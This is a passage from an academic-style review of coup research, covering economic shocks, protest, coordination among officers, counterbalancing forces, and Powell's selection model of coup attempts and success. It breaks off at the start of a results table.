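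Good treatment does not always secure loyalty. The guard was loyal in 2026, but it had begun the 2023 coup. *How a mutiny became a(nother) coup* (McCullough and Sandor 2024) describes how the guard's commander and 350 of its members blockaded the president's palace, and how commanders from the other forces then sided with them instead of ending the blockade.

Tiani responded to the attempt with arrests and dismissals. By mid-September, according to the same opponent of the regime, the authorities were holding about forty officers and non-commissioned officers. Tiani had also replaced the armed forces chief, Moussa Salaou Barmou, without giving a reason. Mali's junta had responded similarly to an alleged plot in August 2025, arresting two generals and more than fifty other military personnel. Such purges may break up a conspiracy, but they do not provide ammunition or reinforcements, and they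 take experienced soldiers away from the front. One researcher told AFP that the junta would now put its own protection ahead of the war, which would add to the grievances of the remaining frontline units.

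## Economic crisis, weak legitimacy and protest

A recession, a discredited government or a mass protest may make a coup more likely, either because officers become more willing to remove the ruler or because they expect an attempt to succeed. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Pérez-Liñán and Polga-Hecimovich, in *Explaining military coups and impeachments in Latin America*, put recession and protest among the motives for overthrowing a president. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, put weak growth among the conditions that help plotters coordinate and expect success.

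### Poor countries and bad years

Poor countries have more coups than rich ones, and *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) called poverty the common denominator of coups. *Political Fragility*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), found that the risk falls as income rises to about 2,500 dollars per person, adjusted for local prices, and then levels off. But income does little to explain when coups happen, because a country is usually about as poor in years with a coup as in years without one. Income was also not statistically significant in Powell's 2012 model. Economic growth changes faster, so it may better explain why officers act in one year rather than another.

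Low growth and coups can be correlated because coups damage economies. Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, another IMF paper, estimate that a coup can cut growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years. If soldiers seize power in February and investors leave in March, the annual figures will show a recession in the year of the coup, even though the recession began after it.

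The simplest remedy is to look at the economy in the year before. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza 2000) does this with data on 89 countries from 1950 to 1982. In its model of an autocracy, citizens cannot see which policies the ruler chooses but can see how the economy performs, so a recession counts against him. The paper found that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47 per cent on average, which would raise a yearly risk of 4 per cent to about 6 per cent. Income level had only a weak effect.

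Cebotari and colleagues used data on 192 countries from 1970 to 2019 to compare the years around each coup attempt with calmer periods. They found that economic growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year before an attempt, and about two points lower in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. Growth fell further in the year of the attempt, but they drew no conclusion from this because annual data cannot show whether the fall or the attempt came first.

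They also trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to estimate each country's risk from the previous year's data. Risk was higher when growth was below about 2 to 4 per cent, and stopped falling once growth passed 5 or 6 per cent. Weak growth mattered more in poor countries and in those with a recent coup. In a test on 2020–2022, years left out of the training, the forest ranked all ten countries that had coups, except Myanmar, among the 25 most at risk.

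Using earlier data does not remove every problem, because investors who expect a coup may leave before it happens, and bad government can cause both a recession and a coup. Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, therefore looked for changes in growth that neither plotters nor politicians could have caused, using instrumental-variable estimation with weather as the instrument. Kim estimated the part of each country's growth that rainfall and temperature could explain, then checked whether coup attempts were more common when that part was low.

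In an article about the research, Kim reports that a fall in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points raised the probability of an attempt by about 9 to 11 points. Without the weather step, the estimated increase was only 0.08 to 0.6 points, depending on the source of the growth figures. Kim attributes much of the confusion in earlier research to errors in these figures. Growth rates from the four sources correlated with one another at only 0.49 to 0.78, and random errors in a predictor pull its estimated effect towards zero.

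Measurement error probably explains only part of the gap. If the sources made independent errors of similar size, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that the ordinary estimate captured about half of the true effect, but Kim's two sets of estimates differ by a factor of at least fifteen. Coups that harm the economy cannot explain the gap, because they would make the ordinary estimate too large. More likely, the weather also affects coups in ways that national income does not capture. A drought can raise food prices and provoke protests even if the overall economy barely shrinks. Kim's estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of growth.

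Kim also compared short economic shocks with lasting ones, which helps show whether a slump affects coups through willingness or ability. Kim argues that both kinds make the government easier to overthrow, but a lasting slump also leaves less for the winners. Suppose officers value a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −20 and the status quo at 0, which gives the threshold of 0.67 used earlier. If a drought raises their chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70, they act. If a permanent loss of export income also raises their chance to 0.70 but cuts the value of success to 7, the threshold rises to 0.74 and they don't act.

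Kim used changes in oil prices to capture lasting shocks and found that they had little effect on coup attempts. This is some evidence for ability, since officers should resent a long slump at least as much as a short one. But an oil-exporting government may have savings to protect the army's pay, which would leave officers with no new grievance. The value of holding power does seem to matter. Cebotari and colleagues found that in sub-Saharan Africa a rise in income from natural resources was associated with a higher risk of a coup, even though such a rise usually helps the economy.

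### Legitimacy and mixed regimes

A government is legitimate to the extent that people accept its right to rule. No direct measure of this covers every country back to 1950, so researchers use proxies, mainly the regime's type, age and performance in elections.

Theory gives no clear prediction about whether democracies or dictatorships should have more coups. Officers may feel less entitled to remove a president whom voters chose, and citizens may be more willing to resist a coup against one. But dictators can spend more on coup-proofing and usually punish failed plotters more harshly. If both arguments are right, mixed regimes, which hold elections but restrict the opposition, should be the most exposed, because they have less consent than democracies and less control than full dictatorships.

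The evidence mostly fits this. Cebotari and colleagues found a low risk of coups at both ends of their scale from liberal to autocratic government. Gassebner and colleagues summarise 42 earlier studies, four of which had separate terms for democracies and full autocracies. All four found that both had fewer coups than the regimes in between, though the differences were statistically significant in only two. Cebotari and colleagues found an exception in sub-Saharan Africa, where coups generally occurred under the most autocratic governments.

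Part of the pattern may come from how countries reach the middle of the scale. A dictatorship losing control may count as mixed, and so may a junta preparing elections, but both are vulnerable for reasons other than their mixed institutions. The timing of measurement also matters. In Fiji, the election of April 1987 replaced a government led by indigenous politicians, and coups followed in May and October. A dataset that records each country's regime only in December misses the government that the plotters attacked in May. Gassebner and colleagues therefore determined the regime type month by month for years with coups.

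Legitimacy may also matter more for the outcome of a coup than for the decision to attempt one. According to Gassebner and colleagues, Bell (2016) found that democracy affects whether coups succeed rather than whether they occur. This would mean that democracy at least partly affects plotters' ability to carry out a coup, perhaps because citizens and other officers refuse to cooperate with them.

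The age of a regime is a weaker proxy. If people get used to a system of government, older regimes should face fewer coup attempts. Gassebner and colleagues found almost no relationship between age and coup attempts when they compared countries within the same region. When they compared each country with itself over time, attempts became slightly more common as the regime aged. But they controlled for the time since the last coup, which removes much of the difference between a new regime that came to power in a coup and an old one that did not.

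Wig and Rød (2016), which Gassebner and colleagues also summarize, studied dictatorships and found more coups after elections in which the opposition gained votes and after elections that led to riots or protests. A bad election result or a large protest may persuade officers that the ruler no longer deserves to stay in power. It also shows all of them at the same moment that he is weak.

### Protest

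*Popular protests, coups and information flows*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the 2013 protests against Egypt's President Mohamed Morsi were larger than those that had brought down Hosni Mubarak two years earlier. The army then removed Morsi. The generals may have learned from the crowds that Morsi was unpopular, which would have made his removal seem justified and meant that few people would defend him. Or they may have known this already and needed only to be confident that other commanders would join them.

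The second explanation depends on the protest being public. Suppose two commanders can take the capital only together. Both privately think the president is finished, but each is only 50 per cent sure that the other agrees and will act only if at least 70 per cent sure. They may learn nothing new about the president from a huge demonstration outside the palace, but each knows that the other has seen it too. If this raises their confidence in each other to 80 per cent, they will act because they are better able to coordinate, even though their willingness has not changed.

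Casper and Tyson (2014) modeled this idea formally in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*. In their model, a protest helps elites judge whether the leadership could withstand a coup and makes them more certain of what other elites will do. Because everyone can see the protest, elites give it more weight than the information in it justifies. The model also implies that protests are more useful to plotters where the media are free, since informed citizens are more likely to turn out together against a weak government and stay at home under a strong one.

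Casper and Tyson tested this implication on data from 1989 to 2010 and found that protests had a larger effect on coups in countries with freer media. The effect grew most between a partly free press and a fully free one. Their example of the opposite case is Libya in 2011, where the press was so restricted that ambitious insiders learned little from the protests, and Gaddafi faced a rebellion rather than a coup.

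Their result fits the coordination account but does not rule out the other account, because officers can also learn individually from a free press how unpopular the government is. Press freedom can also help rulers. In the model in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, informed citizens may protest to bring a ruler back after a palace coup.

Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, expected protest to increase both the willingness and the ability to attempt a coup. They argued that it marks the regime as illegitimate, makes coordination easier and leaves foreign governments less likely to punish the plotters. Their monthly data covered 150 countries from 1951 to 2005 and included 403 coup attempts. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, protests near the capital raised the likelihood of an attempt by nearly 250 per cent, while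 protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. The average risk in the data was about 0.5 per cent a month, which the increase near the capital would bring to about 1.8 per cent.

The importance of the capital fits both accounts, since a crowd there is easy for commanders to see and threatens the government more directly. The type of protest is more informative, because nonviolent protests raised the likelihood of a coup attempt by nearly 75 per cent and violent ones by only 13 per cent. If only visibility mattered, the two should have similar effects, since a riot is at least as visible as a march. The difference suggests that officers also care whether a coup would look justified, though some may side with the government when protesters turn violent.

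Protests can also result from a coup that people expect, or from one that plotters are preparing. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, notes that Casper and Tyson allowed for this by estimating protests and coups together, and that Johnson and Thyne used monthly data to establish the order of events. Neither method accounts for an unobserved change that causes both protests and coups, such as a sudden loss of control over the police. Gerling used droughts as an instrument for urban protest in 39 African countries from 1990 to 2007. By making protests last longer, a drought raised the likelihood of a coup attempt by 5.5 percentage points, which roughly doubled the average risk.

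But Gerling attributes the effect of weather on coups to protest, while Kim attributes it to income. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, found that poor rains in sub-Saharan Africa were also followed by more democratic institutions. Weather alone, used as an instrument, cannot separate the effects of protest, income and institutions. Kim finds that part of the effect of growth on coups runs through protest, so adding the two estimates together would count that part twice. Gerling concludes that protest increases both the ability and the disposition of elites to act, which seems the safest reading for now.

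The threat of protest may even protect a ruler from his own elite. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) argues that some autocrats publish economic data partly because this makes it easier for citizens to mobilise. Rival elites then have reason to avoid a split that could allow a popular uprising to remove them all from power. This is compatible with the findings on actual protests, because a coup might trigger protests where there are none, but once protests have begun, removing the ruler may be the elite's best chance of ending them.

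### Testing 66 predictors at once

The estimated effect of almost any predictor depends on what else is in the model. For example, in *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice* (1974), a study of 31 African countries, Alan Wells found that faster population growth was associated with fewer coups in a regression on social and economic variables, but with more coups once he added military variables.

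Gassebner and colleagues dealt with this problem by using extreme bounds analysis, which estimates each predictor's effect in thousands of different models. Their monthly data cover 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

1. They put seven variables in every regression because at least a dozen earlier studies had used them: income, the previous year's growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one.
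2. They took one of the 59 remaining variables, such as strikes, and added it to these seven.
3. They ran the regression with every possible combination of up to three of the other 58 variables, which gives about 32,600 regressions for strikes alone.
4. They recorded the coefficient on strikes and its margin of error each time, and then repeated the process for the next variable.
5. They did all this once comparing countries within the same region, and again comparing each country only with itself over time. The second round leaves out variables that never change. The two rounds together come to just over three million regressions.

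In the original version of the method, a predictor fails if its estimated effect, including the margin of error, reaches the other side of zero in even one regression. Almost no predictor passes this test. Gassebner and colleagues instead pooled the estimates for each variable and measured the share of their distribution on one side of zero. A score of 0.5 means that the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and 1 means that it is always the same. They called a predictor robust if its score was above 0.9, though some researchers prefer 0.95.

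| Predictor | Coup attempts are | Score within regions | Score within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crises | more common | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Higher growth in the previous year | less common | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Any previous coup | more common (within regions) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Purges | more common | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Secure property rights | less common | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Repression | more common | 0.93 | 0.92 |
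| Faster population growth | less common | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| More democracies in the region | less common | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| General strikes | more common | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Civil war | more common | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Riots | more common | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Anti-government demonstrations | more common | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Higher income | less common | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Democracy | more common | 0.62 | 0.53 |

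Growth still predicts coup attempts across Gassebner and colleagues' regressions, but income does not. If they entered growth as a fraction, as the size of their coefficients suggests, a fall of seven percentage points would raise the yearly risk of an attempt by a little over one percentage point. That is much closer to Galetovic and Sanhueza's result than to Kim's. Income may not predict attempts partly because every regression controls for past coups. If poverty led to a country's earlier coups and these made later ones more likely, that part of poverty's effect would be counted as an effect of past coups.

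Democracy also fails the test, but this is not evidence against the claim that mixed regimes are at special risk. The test divides governments only into democracies and autocracies, so it counts each mixed regime as one or the other, although mixed regimes are supposed to differ from both.

Protest is less consistently linked to coup attempts than the studies devoted to it suggest. Strikes pass the test in one round, riots in the other, and demonstrations in neither. However, these measures are yearly counts for the whole country, and Johnson and Thyne found that the effect depends heavily on where a protest takes place and whether it is peaceful.

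A few of the scores just above 0.9 may be due to chance. An irrelevant variable would score that high in a single regression about one time in five, and although pooling thousands of regressions makes this rarer, there were 59 candidate variables. Government crises scored well above 0.9, and one more crisis in a year added about 0.57 percentage points to a monthly coup risk that averages roughly a third of a point. But Gassebner and colleagues appear to have counted crises in the same calendar year as the coup, so some of the crises may have resulted from the coup. Economic growth does not have this problem because they measured it in the year before, which makes it the most convincing predictor among the conditions discussed here.

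None of the military variables passed the test, including the size of the army, its budget and the number of separate forces, the usual measure of counterbalancing. Gassebner and colleagues stress that a factor may be relevant even if it fails such a demanding test. Counterbalancing, like purges, may look less effective than it is if the rulers most at risk use it most.

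## Coordination, rival forces and the ability to succeed

The outcome of a coup attempt depends mostly on soldiers who took no part in planning it. Plotters rarely command more than a few units, so the rest of the armed forces must decide within hours whether to join them, resist or wait. When plotters estimate their chance of success, p in the earlier inequality, they are therefore largely predicting what other officers will do.

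In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied how those officers choose. He interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and compiled a list of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Albrecht and colleagues report that the list contains 471 attempts, 238 of them successful. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer may dislike the plotters and still join them because he expects everyone else to.

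### A game between two units

Singh uses a textbook game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want different things but would both rather agree than go separate ways. In an illustrative case, a capital has two army units. Unit A sympathises with the plotters and unit B prefers the government, but if they choose different sides they have to fight each other, which is the worst result for both.

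| | Unit B backs the coup | Unit B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A backs the coup | A gets 3, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| Unit A backs the government | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |

There are two stable outcomes, one with both units behind the coup and one with both behind the government. In either, a unit that changed sides alone would be worse off.

Suppose A's commander thinks B will back the coup with probability q. His expected payoff is 3q from backing it and 1 − q from backing the government, so he joins if q is above one quarter. By the same calculation, B's commander joins if he thinks the probability that A will join is above three quarters. He needs to be much surer than A's commander, but he will join a coup he dislikes if he is confident enough that it will win.

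Officers' beliefs therefore matter as much as their weapons. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book, uses Moscow in August 1991 as its main example. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

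A game with two stable outcomes cannot predict which one will occur. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, deal with this by assuming that nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. Each of them receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of θ and joins if the signal is below a common cut-off. Someone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, while someone who stays out gets nothing. When the signals are very accurate, the model implies that a coup succeeds if

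θ ≤ b / (b + k)

With b at 10 and k at 20, a coup can bring down only a regime that would fall if a third of the potential participants joined. If k, the penalty for joining a failed coup, drops to 10, a coup can bring down a regime that would fall only if half joined. The plotters' ability to succeed thus depends partly on how willing people outside the plot are to join, given what they themselves could gain or lose.

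### Battles and elections

Luttwak's handbook treats a coup more like a small battle, which the side with better tactics and stronger forces should win. Singh objects that the two sides belong to the same country and want to govern it, so the losers usually surrender or flee before much fighting. Rabinowitz (2019) reports in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause. This would help explain why coups cause so few deaths.

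Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, describes a case of this kind. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. The chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down rather than provoke a civil war. His retreat also fits the battle view, since he would probably have lost the war. The Soviet case is better evidence for Singh's argument because the stronger side gave up.

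Others see a coup as an informal election among officers, who support whichever side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They said they tried to back the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Their answers are not conclusive, because officers may play down their politics when they explain such a choice years later.

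Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology, and points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach offers two cases from before 1950. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, many of their colleagues at first believed that the whole army had joined the plot. But both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would never follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, and the attempt collapsed once it was clear that he had survived. In February 1936 a group of junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers. The army's leaders were divided until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down, after which nobody important could support it.

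These cases show that ideology can decide a coup, but they are also compatible with treating coups as coordination games. Once the emperor had spoken, every officer, even one who privately sympathised with the rebels, had good reason to expect his colleagues to obey.

Singh also thinks civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers. Böhmelt and colleagues accept his model but argue that he overstates this point. They cite Burkina Faso, where the presidential guard attempted a coup in September 2015. Protests showed that the guard did not control most of the country, and four days later the regular army's leaders announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government. They also quote the Brazilian general Golbery do Couto e Silva, who took part in several coup attempts in the 1960s. He said activists are always a minority among officers and have to win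 over the rest. The activists wait for a consensus to avoid bloodshed or a split in the army, so they need public opinion to help them convince the military.

In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station, as Singh's theory would predict, but President Erdoğan still reached the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that no side in a modern country can monopolise the news, and that Singh should reconsider his view of street protests. Civilians probably influence a coup in progress much as protests influence one beforehand, by changing what officers expect one another to do.

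### Success by rank

Singh's main statistical evidence is that attempts led by senior officers succeed more often. He classes attempts by generals as coming from the top, those by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels as from the middle, and those by captains and below as from the bottom. Albrecht and colleagues instead sort leaders by political position, calling insiders "elite officers" and outsiders "combat officers".

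| Who led the attempt | Share that succeeded | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the hierarchy | Almost 70% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Middle | Just over 40% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Bottom | Under 30% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Elite officers (191 attempts) | 76.4% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |
| Combat officers (286 attempts) | 29% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |

The two classifications differ more than their labels suggest. Of the attempts that Albrecht and colleagues attribute to combat officers, 49 had a general among the plotters, while 40 of those they attribute to elite officers had none.

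In Singh's theory, generals do better because they can use their authority and connections to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded. When the top commanders agree on a coup, as Turkey's did in 1980, officers below them follow orders. Junior officers have troops but lack this authority. They can sometimes gain it by recruiting generals, as the middle-ranking officers behind Turkey's 1960 coup did when they brought in four at a late stage. That coup succeeded although the chief of the general staff opposed it.

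Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, objects that Singh's statistics rest on only two correlates of success, rank and the outcomes of past coups. Senior officers may win because they control more force, in which case the battle view would explain the figures equally well.

Generals may also be choosier about when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate reflects their ratio of risk to reward rather than the regimes they attack. Suppose a general with a comfortable post needs a 0.75 chance of success before he acts, and a captain with little to lose needs only 0.25. The general will win a larger share of his attempts even if both face the same range of opportunities. This could also explain why combat officers keep trying despite their poor record. They made 36 of the 54 attempts since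 2000 in Albrecht and colleagues' data.

Coordination, firepower or caution could therefore explain the gap between ranks, and probably all three contribute. Singh's case studies, particularly of Moscow, support his theory more directly.

### Rival forces

If a coup depends on soldiers choosing the same side, a ruler can protect himself by creating a force that will not join the others. In 1999 James Quinlivan described how the rulers of Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria did this. Each had a parallel armed force that answered to him separately from the regular army and had family, tribal or sectarian ties to the regime. Such a force needs only enough strength and loyalty to resist rebel units near the centre of government, as Niger's presidential guard did in August 2026, not to defeat the whole army. Quinlivan also described security agencies with overlapping duties that watched the army and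 reported to the ruler through separate channels.

Syria's history seems to support the idea. According to Hale, the country had at least eight coups between 1949 and 1970, and then the Assads ruled without interruption until the civil war that began in 2011. But De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, warns against relying on examples of rulers who counterbalanced their armies and survived, because something else may have kept them in power.

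Rival forces might make a plot harder to organise, since the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Powell expected this effect in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012). Rival forces might also give some soldiers a reason to fight the coup once it starts. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found much more evidence for this second effect than for the first.

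The resistance comes from what economists call a commitment problem. Plotters can promise a presidential guard that it will keep its privileges under the new regime, but nothing forces them to honor the promise after they win. They may even have good reason to disband the guard, because the deposed ruler could use it to return.

Suppose unit B in the payoff table is a guard whose members expect this to happen. A successful coup is now worth −1 to them even if they join it, so they do better by backing the government whatever A does. A's commander then gets 0 from backing the coup and 1 from backing the government. If he knows the guard will back the government, he does too, and only one stable outcome remains.

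De Bruin tested the idea more widely with data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, compiled from more than 2,200 sources. She counted forces outside the regular military's chain of command. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with such forces. VanMeter, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reports that military strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, so it is unlikely to explain the result. But counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

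The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also compared four rulers who created new forces. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba set up paramilitary police and kept power. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and Modibo Keïta of Mali a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew both. Nkrumah's fall suggests that presidential guards can still provoke a backlash in some countries, even though they had no significant effect on average.

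Counterbalancing also makes the worst result in the payoff table more likely, because a guard that resists a coup may have to fight. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but the risk is higher where an armed counterweight exists.

### Conflicting results on attempts and outcomes

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with data from 1975 to 1999. They argued that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which further division may raise it again. They found strong support for this U-shaped pattern in coup attempts but not in coup outcomes.

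Research of this kind often measures how divided a military is using the effective number of ground forces, which is 1 divided by the sum of each force's squared share of the troops. An army with 80 per cent of the troops and a guard with 20 per cent count as 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5 forces. Two equal forces count as 2, and neither can expect to overpower the other. Four equal forces count as 4. Each is weaker, but two or three of them might combine, so coup risk plausibly rises again.

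The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. A small but loyal guard barely changes the effective number of forces, although it may be enough to stop a coup. Two large armies of equal size raise that number much more, even though both may be under the regular chain of command. Böhmelt and Pilster's test of outcomes also used much less data than their test of attempts, because it could include only country-years with a coup attempt, so it could easily have missed an effect on success.

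Other results do not resolve the disagreement. Jin (2024) reports in *Coup-proofing* that Powell found no significant effect of the number of ground forces on coup attempts or their success, although his estimates for paramilitary forces suggest that they reduce both. Gutmann, who worked on the test of 66 predictors described earlier, writes in a review of De Bruin's book that he remains unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would like to see how her findings on success change with other measures.

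### Why plotters may still try

Jin asks why counterbalancing does not prevent coup attempts in the first place if it makes plotters less able to succeed. One reason is that it can also make plotters more willing to try. A new force takes money, recruits and status from the army, and officers may read it as a sign that the ruler no longer trusts them.

The officers in the earlier examples value success at 10 and failure at −20, and they hold back because their 0.60 chance of success is below their threshold of 0.67. If the ruler then creates a militia that cuts their chance to 0.55 but also lowers the value of the status quo from 0 to −5, the threshold falls to (20 − 5) / (10 + 20), or 0.50. Their chance is now above the threshold, so they attempt a coup even though it is less likely to succeed than before.

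A new force needs time to recruit and train, so officers may see the months after its creation as their last good chance to stage a coup. This would fit De Bruin's finding that attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates such a force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential to dividing the security forces without provoking retaliation, and examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's chances of doing so.

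Resentment and haste explain the risk from new forces better than they explain why old ones fail to deter coup attempts. After ten years, most officers should have adjusted to a guard, and it should discourage at least some of them. If plotters judged their chances accurately and still required the same chance of success before acting, a stronger guard would mean fewer attempts, but those that went ahead could succeed about as often as before. Capozza uses this reasoning to explain why the success rate has stayed near one half while attempts have become much rarer. Böhmelt and Pilster find roughly this pattern, with an effect on attempts but none on outcomes.

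In De Bruin's results, counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not reduce their number, so some plotters must be misjudging the opposition or accepting worse odds. Misjudgement is plausible if counterbalancing works mainly through resistance to the coup, because plotters can see that a guard exists but cannot be sure whether its members will fight until the coup has begun.

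Counterbalancing may still deter attempts, but the effect would be hard to see in the data if the rulers most at risk use it most. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out as the reason attempts rise after a ruler creates a new force. If rulers with many enemies are also easier to overthrow, the same bias would make her finding on success harder to dismiss, because counterbalancing would have lowered the success rate despite their weakness.

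## Statistical models of coup attempts and coup success

Many statistical studies before 2012 combined coup attempts and their outcomes in a single measure. Londregan and Poole left failed coups out of their main analysis because "there is no such thing as 'half a coup'", and Alesina and colleagues did the same in 1996. Other researchers used the Total Military Involvement Score, which gives a country five points for a successful coup, three for a failed one and one for a reported plot, so five reported plots count as much as one successful coup. Powell objected that a theory about the decision to attempt a coup gives no reason to weight attempts by their outcomes. He describes his analysis as the first to separate attempts from outcomes in a large sample of countries.

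Counts of successful coups alone cannot separate willingness from ability. If the yearly risk of a successful coup is 2 per cent, a pay rise that halves the number of attempts and a presidential guard that halves the success rate would each cut it to 1 per cent.

### Why separate regressions can mislead

Researchers can use one regression on all country-years to explain coup attempts and another on the attempts alone to explain success. The second is prone to selection bias because plotters choose when to act, and nobody sees how the coups they decided against would have gone.

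Suppose half of all plots have a 30 per cent chance of success and the other half an 80 per cent chance, regardless of how well the army is paid. Badly paid officers attempt any plot with a chance above 25 per cent, so they attempt them all and succeed 55 per cent of the time. Well-paid officers require a chance of at least 70 per cent, so they attempt only the better plots and succeed 80 per cent of the time. In a regression on attempts alone, good pay would appear to raise the chance of success, even though it has no effect on any plot's chance.

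Researchers could correct for this if they knew how strong each plot was. But no dataset covering many countries records whether the commander of the nearest tank battalion had joined, or whether the plotters had an ally in the presidential guard.

### The selection model

A selection model estimates the two equations together and allows for unrecorded factors that affect both. Powell uses a version that Van de Ven and Van Praag published in 1981, which adapts James Heckman's 1979 model to yes-or-no outcomes. For each country-year i,

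A*ᵢ = zᵢγ + uᵢ, and an attempt occurs (Aᵢ = 1) if A*ᵢ > 0

Y*ᵢ = xᵢβ + eᵢ, and the attempt succeeds (Yᵢ = 1) if Y*ᵢ > 0

The data include Yᵢ only where Aᵢ = 1. A*ᵢ is the unobserved underlying tendency towards an attempt, and Y*ᵢ is the underlying tendency of an attempt to succeed. zᵢ lists the recorded predictors of attempts, such as spending per soldier, and γ lists their coefficients. xᵢ and β are the corresponding predictors and coefficients for success. The error terms uᵢ and eᵢ represent all influences missing from the data. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them.

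Every country-year then has one of three results, with these probabilities:

No attempt: 1 − Φ(zᵢγ)

A successful attempt: Φ₂(zᵢγ, xᵢβ; ρ)

A failed attempt: Φ(zᵢγ) − Φ₂(zᵢγ, xᵢβ; ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ₂ is its two-variable counterpart and gives the probability that both tendencies are above zero. A computer searches for the values of γ, β and ρ that make the record of years without an attempt, failed attempts and successful attempts most probable.

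A positive ρ means that the unrecorded factors behind attempts also help them succeed, as when a respected general secretly joins a plot. A negative ρ would fit desperate plotters, such as officers who learn that the police are coming for them and act before they are ready. If ρ is zero, two separate regressions are enough. The textbook chapter *Endogenous Sample Selection* states more generally that researchers can ignore selection when the unobserved factors that put a case into the sample are independent of those that affect its outcome.

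The distortion is larger when attempts are rarer. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and 16 per cent of attempts in each of two countries would succeed if attempts happened at random. In the first country, officers attempt a coup in 20 per cent of years, and about 37 per cent of these attempts succeed. In the second, better pay has reduced the frequency of attempts to 4 per cent of years, and about 53 per cent succeed, because the few plots that still go ahead have stronger unrecorded advantages on average.

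### Powell's estimates

Powell published this analysis twice in 2012. The journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000. According to its abstract, paying soldiers well and dividing the armed forces both deter coups, and characteristics of the military matter far more than the economy. In *Parsing the Relationship Between Coup Attempts and Civil Conflict Onsets*, Hendrickson (2015) reran the article's equation for coup attempts and listed its predictors, which include spending per soldier, the change in military spending, the size of the army, the effective number of military organisations, income, growth, regime type, and a measure of instability based on events such as riots and purges.

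All the estimates below come from Powell's dissertation, which extends the data to 2008. Its basic model uses 5,002 country-years to estimate the chance of a coup attempt, and the 231 of those with at least one attempt to estimate the chance of success. Powell expected better-funded soldiers to be less willing to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if they did. He expected rival forces to discourage attempts by lowering the chance of success. In the table, "typical" means a change from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

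| Predictor | Change | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Country-years in the success stage |
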